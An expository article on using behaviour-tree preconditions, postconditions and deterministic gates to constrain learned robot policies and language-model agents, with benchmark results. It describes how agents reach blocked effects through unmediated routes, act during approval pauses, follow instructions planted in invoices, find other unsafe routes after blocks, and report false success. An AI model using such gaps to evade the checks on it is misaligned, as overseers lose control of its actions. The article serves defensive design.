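# Behaviour-tree precondition and postcondition checks around learned agents: what they can and cannot enforce

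## What behaviour trees, learned agents and safety properties are

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training, such as a neural network that steers a robot arm or a language model that can call software tools. Training makes such an agent good on average. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train robot controllers, looks for the controller with the highest expected reward, which does not guarantee good behaviour on any particular run. Language models come with no stronger guarantee. In *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents*, Kelley (2024) describes them as frequently brittle in unexpected ways and in need of a good deal of surrounding software. Engineers therefore often leave the learned agent unchanged and add a wrapper, a fixed, non-learned layer that every action has to pass through. One way to build the wrapper is with a behaviour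 tree, a control structure in which an action runs only when stated conditions hold and counts as done only when a stated result holds.

What a wrapper can enforce depends a good deal on the agent inside it. One example is a mobile robot that places a cup on a table in a room with people. A learned policy, which maps sensor readings to motor commands, moves its arm. Another is a payments assistant, a language model that reads invoices and calls a function, pay(recipient, amount), to transfer real money. The robot takes a few seconds to put down the cup and can be stopped halfway, whereas a call to pay finishes almost at once and may be impossible to reverse.

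### How a behaviour tree runs

Behaviour trees come from computer games. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that it is unclear who had the idea first. One early account is Isla's *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (2005), which describes a shooter whose characters chose among about 50 behaviours. Roboticists adopted behaviour trees later, and Nav2, the navigation software for the open-source robot platform ROS 2, now uses them.

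The tree has one root at the top and leaves at the bottom. The leaves do the work, and the nodes in between select which leaf runs. At short, regular intervals, the root sends a signal called a tick down the tree. In the worked example in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, 2016), a tick comes every 0.1 seconds. A node runs only if the tick reaches it, and it reports one of three statuses to its parent: Success, Failure, or Running, meaning it has not finished. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) illustrates these with a robot grasping a cup. On Success, the robot can lift the cup. On Failure, it might try the grasp again or get a better sensor reading of the cup's position. On Running, it is probably best to let the grasp continue for a while.

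A leaf is either a condition node or an action node. A condition node evaluates a predicate, a true-or-false test such as "the cup is in the gripper", and immediately returns Success or Failure, never Running. It changes nothing in the world. An action node issues commands and may return Running for hundreds of ticks before it succeeds or fails.

Two kinds of inner node are enough for most purposes. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first that does not succeed, and returns that child's status to its parent. It returns Success only if every child succeeds. A Fallback also ticks its children from left to right, but it stops at the first that does not fail and returns that child's status. It returns Failure only if every child fails. A Sequence is roughly a logical "and" and a Fallback a logical "or", except that the order of the children matters, because later children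 are not ticked once an earlier one has determined the result.

Much of the value of a behaviour tree as a wrapper depends on the Running status. Iovino and colleagues point out that early versions lacked it, so an agent had to finish its current task before starting another, even if, say, a fire alarm went off in the meantime. Because an action can now return Running and every tick starts again from the root, the tree rechecks the conditions to the left of a running action at each tick, and stops the action as soon as one of them changes so that the action should no longer run. Some libraries also offer a Sequence with memory, which skips children that have already succeeded. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) recommends it only where no unexpected event can undo finished work, as on a fixed production line, so it is poorly suited to a room with people in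 it.

The three statuses can't carry data such as an amount of money or the position of a cup, so nodes share it through a blackboard, a store of named entries. In Dendron, Kelley's software library for putting language models into behaviour trees, every node can read from the blackboard and write to it. In the payments assistant, the language model would write the proposed recipient and amount to the blackboard, condition nodes would compare those entries with the company's records, and the node that calls pay would read the same entries. Robots use blackboards in much the same way. On the industrial platform that Intrinsic's *Behavior trees* documents, a condition can be a formula over blackboard entries, such as one that checks whether the confidence score of a position estimate exceeds 0.75.

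### Postcondition, precondition, action

From these parts designers build one small tree again and again:

Fallback(Postcondition, Sequence(Precondition, Action))

The postcondition is what should hold once the action has done its work, and the precondition is what must hold before the action may run. It may seem odd to put the postcondition first, but this is what stops the agent from doing a job that is already done. For the robot the tree reads:

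Fallback(cup on table, Sequence(cup in gripper, robot at table, nobody within half a metre of the arm, place cup))

Here the precondition has three parts, each a separate condition node, and "place cup" is the learned policy. Suppose the robot is already standing at the table with the cup in its gripper, nobody is near, placing the cup takes three seconds, and a tick comes every tenth of a second. An ordinary successful run goes as follows.

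| Tick | Cup on table | The three preconditions | Place cup | Status at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Success | Running; the arm starts to move | Running |
| 2 to 29 | Failure | Success | Running; the arm lowers the cup | Running |
| 30 | Failure | Success | Running; the gripper opens | Running |
| 31 | Success | no tick | no tick | Success |

On the first tick, the Fallback checks its left child, the postcondition, which fails because the cup is still in the air, so it ticks the Sequence. All three preconditions succeed and the tick reaches the learned policy, which sends its first motor command and returns Running up to the root. The next 29 ticks follow the same path and test every condition again. On tick 31 the cup is standing on the table, so the Fallback gets Success from its left child and ticks nothing further to the right. The policy therefore never has to signal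 that it has finished.

The payments version has the same shape:

Fallback(ledger shows the invoice as paid, Sequence(recipient on the approved list, amount equal to the invoice, pay))

If the ledger is up to date, a second run on the same invoice ends at the first node and no money moves twice.

What exactly does the pattern establish? Ögren and Sprague treat each status as a set of states of the world, and with their rules for Sequence and Fallback the answer takes two lines. Write Succ(X), Fail(X) and Run(X) for the states in which node X returns each status, and call the postcondition C, the precondition P and the action A. The action receives a tick only in the states

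Fail(C) ∩ Succ(P)

that is, where the result does not yet hold and the precondition does. The whole pattern returns Success in the states

Succ(C) ∪ (Fail(C) ∩ Succ(P) ∩ Succ(A))

The second part of that union relies on the action's own word, so the pattern can report success wrongly.

The first formula restricts when the learned agent gets control, but not what the agent does with it, and most of the difficulty lies there. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for moving, grasping and placing inside the tree of a warehouse robot. They warn that controllers trained without regard to the tree can be greedy or unsafe. A placing controller may drift away from the goal or drop the item early, so that the moving or grasping controller has to do its part again. This can happen even when every condition in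 the tree is correct.

### Building the tree backwards from the goal

If the robot starts in the kitchen with an empty gripper, the tree above returns Failure on the first tick and the robot stays where it is. This does no harm, but the cup doesn't get to the table. The standard remedy is backward chaining. In the version by Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren, the designer lists the available actions, each with its preconditions and postconditions. The algorithm starts by ticking a tree containing only the goal conditions. Whenever the tree returns Failure, the algorithm replaces a failed condition with a small tree of the canonical shape that has that condition as its postcondition, then ticks the larger tree.

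For the robot, "cup in gripper" fails first, and in its place comes

Fallback(cup in gripper, Sequence(gripper empty, robot near cup, grasp cup))

Now "robot near cup" fails, and a subtree that drives the robot to the cup replaces that condition. Once the robot has the cup, "robot at table" fails, and a subtree that drives the robot to the table replaces that condition too. Where several actions lead to the same result, they all go under one Fallback. In Colledanchise and Ögren's book, an agent trying to get into a house opens the door if it is unlocked, and otherwise breaks it open if the door is weak and the agent has a crowbar.

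The finished tree handles many surprises without replanning. If the cup slips out of the gripper on the way to the table, "cup in gripper" returns Failure on the next tick, and the tick goes to the grasping subtree. If someone else puts the cup on the table, the goal condition succeeds and the robot is done.

All of this assumes that each action has the effect listed for it. *CABTO* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, makes the assumption explicit by describing each action twice, once by its intended effect and once by the effect its control policy actually has. In a well-designed tree, the two match whenever the precondition holds. Nobody has shown that they match for a learned policy, so the listed effect is an unverified assumption about what training has produced.

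Backward chaining has another side that matters more for a wrapper than for a planner. The method treats a failed precondition as something to bring about, and a precondition that expresses a prohibition is not like that. Suppose that "recipient on the approved list" fails and that the list of actions includes one that adds a recipient to the approved list. The algorithm will attach it, and the payments assistant will then approve its own payees. So the designer has to decide which conditions the tree may try to make true and which it may only test. (There is room in between: a subtree that asks the account holder for approval seems harmless enough.)

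### Safety properties and liveness properties

"Safe" has a narrower meaning in computer science than in ordinary speech. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) made it precise in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. An execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after finitely many steps, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of execution can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later.

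For the robot, "the arm never moves while a person is within half a metre of it" is a safety property, because once the arm has moved with a person that close, nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. "The cup eventually stands on the table" is a liveness property, because however long an observer has waited, the robot might still put the cup there. For the payments assistant, "no money ever goes to a recipient who is not on the approved list" is a safety property, and "the assistant eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property.

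The safety properties alone are easy to satisfy. A robot that never moves satisfies them, and so does an assistant that refuses every invoice. "The cup stands on the table within two minutes" is also a safety property, though it is easy to mistake for a liveness property like the one above. The deadline makes it a safety property because after two minutes anyone can see whether the robot has broken it.

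Alpern and Schneider classify the following requirement as a safety property. If a program starts in a state that satisfies its precondition, it does not end in a state that violates its postcondition. The requirement that the program ends at all is a liveness property. Requiring an action to finish correctly therefore combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be expressed as such a combination, which is why formal results on what a runtime check can enforce start from this distinction.

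The parts of a wrapper that protect such properties include gates, monitors, shields and safe controllers. A gate allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. The recipient check before pay is a gate, and so is a condition that a user of Intrinsic's platform attaches to a node, since the node fails without starting if the condition is false. A monitor watches an execution and reports violations, whether or not it can prevent them. A program that checks the ledger every night and flags payments to unknown recipients is a monitor. A shield is a gate that uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions always leave a safe continuation, and allows only those. For the robot, a shield would rule out a speed at which the arm could not brake in time if a person stepped forward, even if nobody is close yet. A safe controller is a trusted, non-learned controller that takes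 over when a safety condition fails. It can be as simple as the emergency stop in the warehouse of Rietz and colleagues, which stops the robot when it is no longer safe from a forklift. It can also fly a drone, as in the example that Colledanchise and Ögren sketch in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*. The drone's tree is a Sequence of two children. The first keeps the altitude above 1,000 feet, and the second performs the mission but gets control only while the first returns Success.

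## Preconditions: checking before an action starts

In the payments tree, the two conditions to the left of `pay` are checked first. The assistant may propose any payment, but the tree runs `pay` only if the recipient is on the approved list and the amount matches the invoice. Checks like these require only a description of the proposed action and a few facts to compare it with, so they work without any account of how the language model arrived at its proposal.

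### What happens at the gate

Suppose the assistant has read an invoice and proposes pay(Hartley Paper, 1,840). The wrapper then goes through four steps.

1. It intercepts the call, so no money has moved yet.
2. It builds a record of the proposal: the type of action, its arguments, and whatever state the decision depends on, in this case the approved list and the stored invoice.
3. It evaluates each predicate on the record. The predicates are deterministic, which means that the same record always gives the same answer.
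4. If every predicate is true, the call runs unchanged. If one is false, the wrapper discards the call and gives the assistant a message, such as "recipient not on the approved list", in place of the payment's result.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write such a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Their gates only read. They change nothing in the database and call no language model.

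The source of the facts in the record matters a good deal. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into gates and takes facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages. If the assistant writes that the account holder has approved a transfer, the record doesn't change. A user's "yes" covers only one attempt, so if a payment fails, the assistant has to ask again before retrying.

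A designer also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. In Yu and colleagues' system, a rule of the form "block until the user has confirmed" blocks the call when there is no record of a confirmation, while a rule of the form "block while the booking is basic economy" lets the call through if the fare class is unknown. They therefore prefer the first form for anything that involves consent. Reddy and colleagues let the call proceed if a gate crashes. That is reasonable in an experiment on task success, but I would not want it in a system that controls a company's bank account.

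What does all this guarantee? Suppose that every action which can move money passes through the gate, and that the predicates are true only for permitted payments. Then no forbidden payment ever happens. If one did, it would have passed through the gate, so the predicates would have been true of it, so it would have been permitted after all. The argument never mentions the agent. It holds for a well-trained model, a badly trained one, and one that is following malicious instructions hidden in an invoice. (It does assume that the facts stay true between the check and the payment, which is the next section's problem.)

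A wrong predicate breaks this guarantee only if it allows too much. A predicate that blocks permitted payments violates no safety property, though it can make the assistant useless. Yu and colleagues found many such rules when they had a language model extract rules from policy documents. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural defects. In a retail policy, the model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so the precondition could never be satisfied. Their compiler catches this case mechanically by exempting from a rule any tool that can make the rule's own condition true.

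Other mistakes appear only when the check is run. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. Replayed on old transcripts, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

### A second route to the same effect

The payments assistant might also be given a general web client for looking up suppliers. If the company's bank accepts payment orders over the web and the login details are on the same machine, the assistant can then transfer money without calling pay. The gate still ensures that every call to pay is legitimate, but the guarantee no longer holds, because it depended on pay being the only way to move money. A tool that edits supplier records is nearly as bad, since the assistant could use it to change the account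 number behind an approved name.

Security engineers call the missing requirement complete mediation. *Metis* (2026), which describes a gate for software agents, concludes that a gate must report which paths to an effect it covers. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, stored memory and package installation as such paths, and does not extend its guarantee to any path that a deployment leaves outside the gate. Even careful designers can miss some paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the gate in an operating system's kernel, first claimed that all 123 paths went through the gate, then withdrew the claim and disclosed six system calls that did not.

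The second route can also depend on timing. Many agent frameworks let a person approve an action before it runs. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks, five of which offer approval before execution. In all five, the pause held up only the branch waiting for approval. An action proposed alongside it ran during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop that action. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models and unmodified frameworks. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models tended to make changes one at a time, so the problem did not show up.

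Khan's remedy is a separate program outside the framework that must approve every side effect. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per write, but it too works only if every side effect goes through it. *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor at the boundary of the machine on which the agent runs, because a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares. A simpler measure for the payments assistant is to keep the bank login inside the gate's own process, so that a payment order from anywhere else fails.

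### Gated Behavior Trees

*Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines gates with a tree extracted from agents' logs. The agent is a language model in OpenHands, a sandbox where it can edit files, run programs and browse the web. Li and colleagues cut successful runs into short steps, such as finding a failing test and opening the file it refers to, and merge the steps into a single tree.

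A small program walks down a Gated Behavior Tree. The language model proposes its next step in words, the program looks for a child node with a matching description, and the model carries out that one step. Unlike the trees described so far, a Gated Behavior Tree has no Sequences or Fallbacks, and nothing re-evaluates it from the root several times a second.

The gates are much closer to the preconditions above. They apply to high-risk operations: writing or deleting files, starting processes, sending data over the network and reading sensitive material. Before each one, the wrapper builds a record directly from the sandbox's state. It includes the operation type, the full file path or web domain, the process involved, the size and type of any data, and up to four earlier high-risk operations from the same step. The gates read these fields and never the model's summaries, so a summary that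 describes a deletion as routine cleanup does not change the path they check.

Global gates apply to every high-risk operation. One is a few lines of code that reject any write outside the workspace. Others pass the content to Llama Guard, a learned safety classifier, so they are only as reliable as that classifier.

Node-local gates apply at particular nodes of the tree and come from recorded violations. When the sandbox reports a violation, Li and colleagues replay the run, shrink it to the shortest stretch of operations that still triggers the report, and find the nodes that stretch belongs to. A language model then drafts a predicate for those nodes in ordinary code. The system accepts the predicate only if it rejects every recorded unsafe case and at most 2% of a collection of harmless ones.

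Gates may change later, but only under a constraint. For every record c in the collection of unsafe cases,

if g_old(c) = reject, then g_new(c) = reject.

Li and colleagues checked 18,400 rejected records, and none got through a later version of the gate. This check prevents later versions from accepting violations that were already blocked, but it does not guarantee that a gate will reject a new case that differs from an old one in, say, the file path.

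The main experiments use gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the base model, which is very old by current standards. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues, and WebArena contains 812 tasks on websites. Li and colleagues used no logs from either benchmark to build the tree. The "basic tree" is the tree as first extracted, and the "repaired tree" is the version they improved using failures on other benchmarks. An unsafe success is a solved task with a violation along the way.

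**SWE-bench Verified**

| System | Success | Coverage | Violations | Unsafe success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 34.6% | – | 2.8% | 1.2% | 208,000 |
| Global gates only | 38.8% | – | 0.8% | 0.2% | 196,000 |
| Basic tree | 50.2% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 148,000 |
| Repaired tree | 73.6% | 86.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 126,000 |

**WebArena**

| System | Success | Coverage | Violations | Unsafe success | Tokens per task |
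|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 19.7% | – | 3.4% | 1.0% | 94,000 |
| Global gates only | 19.3% | – | 0.9% | 0.2% | 88,000 |
| Basic tree | 53.0% | 76.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 60,000 |
| Repaired tree | 66.9% | 78.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 52,000 |

Most of the safety gain comes from the global gates, and nearly all of the gain in success comes from following the tree. On SWE-bench Verified, the gates alone reduced violations from 2.8% to 0.8% (from 14 issues to 4), while success rose only from 34.6% to 38.8%. On WebArena, they cut violations from 28 tasks to 7, and success stayed about the same.

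The tree may add some safety too. With it, the model attempted 4.9 high-risk operations per software issue, compared with 6.2 under the global gates alone. Violations also fell further, from 4 issues to 1, but these counts are too small to support a strong conclusion. The evidence for node-local gates is weaker still. When Li and colleagues removed them from the repaired tree, violations rose from 1 to 2 on SWE-bench Verified and from 2 to 3 on WebArena.

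Coverage is the share of tasks on which the tree was in control from start to finish. A task counts as covered if the system confidently assigns it to one task family and every proposed step matches a node well enough. On the 430 covered software issues, success was 80.2% with the repaired tree and 39.8% with only the global gates. On the other 70, success with the tree was 32.9%, the same as for the base agent. Covered issues do not seem to be just the easy ones, since the agent with only the global gates did about as well on them as on the whole benchmark. For uncovered tasks, Li and colleagues claim only the protection of the global gates.

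They add that a gate can miss a violation if its record leaves out the relevant state. If the payments record contains the supplier's name but not the account number, an invoice with a familiar name and a fraudster's account number passes every check. The short history in Li and colleagues' records causes a similar problem. A gate can catch an agent that reads a secret file and sends it out two operations later, but may miss one that writes five other files in between. Enforcing limits on running totals, such as a daily spending cap, requires an even longer history. The violation figures are similarly limited, because they count only what the sandbox's own monitors could detect.

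### When a gate helps the agent succeed

Reddy and colleagues found that a gate raised task success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, even though a gate only takes options away from an agent. The tools in that benchmark are permissive. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even one that the airline's written policy says is not eligible. The agent gets no error message and may report success, although the database is now wrong. Of the failures Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, 78% were silent in this way.

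Four gates in front of the tools covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not yet read. With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. The gates help because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, but if a gate blocks it, the agent can still do something else. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was run only once and is treated as suggestive.

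Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Judged against the benchmark's reference solutions, it was right all 161 times it fired. The baggage gate fired 42 times and was right only twice, so a deterministic predicate can still be wrong 95% of the time it fires. In tests with a fifth gate added, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it.

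Gates also have little to do where tools already refuse forbidden calls, as many do in τ²-bench's retail domain. Gates brought no gain there (62.5% without them, 57.8% with them, on eight tasks). They also work only for rules that a program can check from the current state and the proposed call. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds a learned model for judgements about the conversation, which again raises the question of how far to trust such a model.

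Yu and colleagues later ran a larger test on τ²-bench with gemma-4-26B, a model small enough to run on a company's own machines. To keep the evaluation independent, they counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules.

| Domain | Violations among state-changing calls | Task success | Success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 66.3% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Airline, gate | 2.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
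| Retail, no gate | 30.8% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Retail, gate | 6.9% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

For almost all the remaining violations, the gate either had no rule or had not attached the rule to the right tool. If the retail policy is read as letting a single "yes" from the customer cover a whole batch of changes, the gain in success without a violation nearly disappears for retail, but not for the airline.

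Telling a model to be careful can make it safer, but this depends on the model following the instruction each time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this approach on 115 tasks. For GPT-5.4, an instruction to stop and ask before certain changes reduced the share of tasks with a violation from 18.3% to 5.2%, but it also reduced the share of goals achieved from 95.7% to 79.1%.

### Edits that break no rule

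An action can be permitted but premature. For example, a coding agent may edit a function without looking at the code that calls it. No policy forbids the edit, and it may be correct, but the agent doesn't yet have good reason to think so. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for such cases.

At the start of each task, a language model reads the issue and an outline of the code, and lists what the agent should look at before it edits or submits anything. The system translates each item into a check on the agent's log, and discards items it can't translate. For example, "Inspect the callers" becomes a list of particular functions once the agent has proposed which function to edit. Ordinary code then checks the log for the required evidence, and doesn't count the agent's own claim to have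 looked at something. The agent can always read and search, but the system blocks an edit or a submission until the log contains the evidence, and tells the agent what is missing.

On SWE-bench Verified, this raised success from 56.2% to 68.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8% to 80.6% for MiniMax-M2.5. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a commercial coding agent, the gains were 10.4 and 5.0 points. Token use fell by 1.4% to 12.1% in all four set-ups. The blocking seems to matter. In a test on 100 issues, the full system solved 68, while a version that gave the same guidance but never blocked an edit solved 58.

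Xu and colleagues' system deliberately lets an action through after three holds on the same target and records which evidence was missing. They trace the few tasks that the system made worse to these releases. The system therefore does not enforce a safety property such as "no edit before the agent has viewed the callers", because it allows the fourth attempt even if the agent has not viewed them. This may be acceptable for a code change that someone will review later, since it keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it would not be acceptable for a payment. Even a complete log shows only that the agent opened the right files, not that it understood them.

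### What happens after a block

In a behaviour tree, a false precondition makes the Sequence return Failure, and the parent may then try another branch. A language-model agent receives a refusal message and has to find an alternative itself. The message needs to be clear because, as *Kairos* points out, an agent that doesn't know its action was refused will carry on as if it had taken effect. A clear message is not always enough. On one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

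Li and colleagues use the tree to help agents that keep attempting blocked operations. If the gates block the same kind of operation three times within five steps, the program searches for a short, low-risk path to a point where similar tasks ended well, and the model follows it under the same gates. On SWE-bench Verified, this rescued 42 of 67 stalled tasks.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, is more pessimistic. It highlights a finding, called the verifier tax, that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left agents completing fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as "Very Low" because it comes from one unreplicated study.

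That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), ran two fairly small models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with and without a verifier that could reject proposed actions. The 94.1% figure is for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, in the retail domain. It counts individual proposals, so an agent that has three bad proposals rejected in a row contributes three interceptions. The results for whole tasks were as follows.

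| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens, compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

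The rate of safe success (SSR) was close to zero before a verifier was added and did not fall in any of the four cases, so the table doesn't support the claim by Dantas and colleagues that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The verifier only failed to fix the low rate. The verified agents clearly used more tokens, but some of the increase came from a separate planning stage that the other agents lacked.

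The evidence on recovery is also weaker than it seems. Sah and colleagues report that, for GPT-OSS-20B, agents succeeded after an intervention in at most about 21% of cases, and in almost none in complex retail tasks. But the retail figure for that model's recovery from safety rejections comes from three episodes. Across all runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection and no other error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. Blocked agents tended to repeat themselves, stall, or act on information they had not properly established.

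Their verifier was the same language model as the agent, working from a different prompt, rather than the kind of gate described at the start of this section. After three rejections, the system accepted the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it can't explain the results, but we can learn little about deterministic gates from the study. Yu and colleagues' deterministic gate raised safe success substantially, but they used a larger model and counted violations differently. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to the gate and how much to the agent. Yu and colleagues also tested a language-model verifier, rebuilt from the description of a system called PolicyGuard, on their own airline tasks with the same agent. It needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated conversations and made them take 74% longer on average, whereas the deterministic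 gate needs no model calls.

Even a good gate can block legitimate work when permitted and forbidden actions look alike. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. In its banking tasks, a rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. The gate reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, although in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money to a different recipient whom the rule allowed. The same rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In some other AgentDojo tasks, the gate lowered success on legitimate work by as much as 76 percentage points. A payments assistant will regularly receive invoices from new suppliers, so its tree needs a branch that passes refused invoices to a person.

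## Checking again while an action is running

Placing the cup takes three seconds. If the tree tested "nobody within half a metre of the arm" only before the arm began to move, someone who walked up one second later would be standing next to a moving arm for the other two. The payments gate has a similar weakness, because its guarantee holds only if the facts stay true between the check and the payment. A behaviour tree can deal with much of the robot's problem by testing again at every tick, but it mostly can't solve the payment problem, for which databases have better tools.

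### How a tick stops a running action

Suppose a person comes within half a metre just before tick 15 of the earlier example. The check "Nobody within half a metre" now fails, so the Sequence returns Failure without ticking "place cup", which was Running a tenth of a second earlier. The tree then halts the action by signalling it to stop and resetting it to idle. When the person leaves, the check passes, the tree ticks "place cup" again, and the policy restarts with the arm wherever the halt left it.

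Halting an action node on a real robot may not stop the action immediately, although in the behaviour-tree model an action stops when it no longer receives ticks. The node is usually a small program that sends requests to a larger one. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues, 2021) describes a service robot whose "go to location" node sends a request to the navigation software. When the node is halted, it sends a second request, to stop the wheels. The two programs run on separate schedules, so the second request takes time to have an effect. The tree cannot force a component to act on the request.

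In BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, whether the tree can interrupt an action depends on the action's type. Some actions run in their own thread, and ROS's *action_node.h* gives them a flag that is true once the tree has requested a halt. The action's programmer has to write code that reads the flag. In the source code that ROS publishes, the halt sets the flag and then waits for the thread to finish. If a policy runs without reading the flag, the arm therefore keeps moving and the tree can't test any other condition until the thread finishes. The library's synchronous actions can't return Running, so they finish within a single tick and the tree can't interrupt them.

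The node type that the library recommends for long actions has a separate halt function, where the programmer can put the command that stops the motors. Without that command, a motor driver may keep executing the last speed it received after the policy stops sending new ones. Library bugs can also prevent a halt from reaching a running node. According to BehaviorTree.CPP's *Releases*, version 4.9.0 fixed a node that left its child running when the tree halted the node.

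### Nodes that remember

All of this requires a reactive Sequence, which ticks its earlier children again while a later one is running. A Sequence with memory doesn't test for people again once the arm has started to move. Memory is only a convenience, since Colledanchise and Ögren show that a designer can get the same behaviour from a tree without memory by adding conditions such as "step one is done".

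A plain Sequence is reactive in Colledanchise and Ögren's book but has memory in BehaviorTree.CPP. If any child returns Running, the library's Sequence does not tick the previous children again (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*). The library's name for the book's node is ReactiveSequence. If a designer copies the cup tree from the book into the library without changing the node type, the tree looks the same and works in an empty room, but it checks for people only once.

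A ReactiveSequence should contain at most one asynchronous child, meaning one that may take several ticks, according to ROS's *BT::ReactiveSequence Class Reference*. With two, the node would tick the first action again after it had finished, restarting it while the second was running.

BehaviorTree.CPP also lets designers write preconditions as attributes of the action itself. There are four, which ROS lists in the order the library evaluates them. The code that handles them is in ROS's *tree_node.cpp*.

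| Attribute | Before the action starts | While the action is Running |
|---|---|---|
| `_failureIf` | If true, the node returns Failure | No test |
| `_successIf` | If true, the node returns Success | No test |
| `_skipIf` | If true, the tree skips the node | No test |
| `_while` | If false, the tree skips the node | If false, the library halts the node and reports it as skipped |

So a `_failureIf` for "person near the arm" protects only the start of the movement. Putting the action under a ReactiveSequence does not help. In *Precondition not checked in ReactiveSequence*, mrjogo (2025) logged an action that kept running after its `_successIf` became true on the third tick. This is a design decision, and ROS's *Changelog for package behaviortree_cpp* (2025) records that version 4.3.4 stopped evaluating preconditions on a running node.

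The person check should use the `_while` attribute. When the check fails, `_while` stops the action and gives it a fourth status, "skipped". A Sequence passes over a skipped child and goes on to the next one. If the next child were "report the cup as delivered", the robot would stop for the person and then report a delivery that hadn't happened.

The library also has a separate Precondition node, which wraps a single child. The version in ROS's *script_precondition.h* tests its condition on every tick but has no code to halt the child when the condition turns false. Version 4.7.0 (April 2025) changed the node so that it checks once and then lets the child run to completion. Updating the library could therefore stop a robot from checking the condition while an action is running, even if its tree hasn't changed.

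Other libraries work differently. The `EternalGuard` in ROS's `py_trees.decorators` module tests its condition before every tick of the child and stops the child if the condition fails. In the Unity game engine's behaviour trees, a condition guard by default evaluates its condition only on entering the node. Anyone reviewing a wrapper therefore needs to know which library and version it uses before relying on a precondition to stop a running action.

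### Preconditions that the action itself ends

Making every check reactive would be simple but could cause trouble, because some preconditions cannot stay true until the action is done. For example, placing the cup makes "cup in gripper" false. This caused no trouble in the earlier table because the gripper opened on tick 30 and "cup on table" succeeded on tick 31.

Suppose the camera needs 0.3 seconds to recognise that the cup is on the table. For about three ticks, "cup on table" fails, so the Fallback ticks the Sequence. "Cup in gripper" fails there too, and the tree halts the arm with its open fingers still around the cup. In the tree built backwards from the goal, this second failure also sends the tick to the grasping subtree, and the robot picks up the cup it has just put down.

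In the notation used earlier, with postcondition C, precondition P and action A, re-testing P on every tick is harmless only if every correct run of A stays within

Succ(P) ∪ Succ(C)

from start to finish. "Robot at table" meets this requirement, since placing a cup does not move the robot's base. "Nobody within half a metre" is different again. A person can make it false at any time, and then the tree should indeed stop the arm. "Cup in gripper" does not meet the requirement unless the camera is fast enough. One solution is to test it only at the start:

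Fallback(cup on table, Sequence(nobody within half a metre of the arm, robot at table, Sequence with memory(cup in gripper, place cup)))

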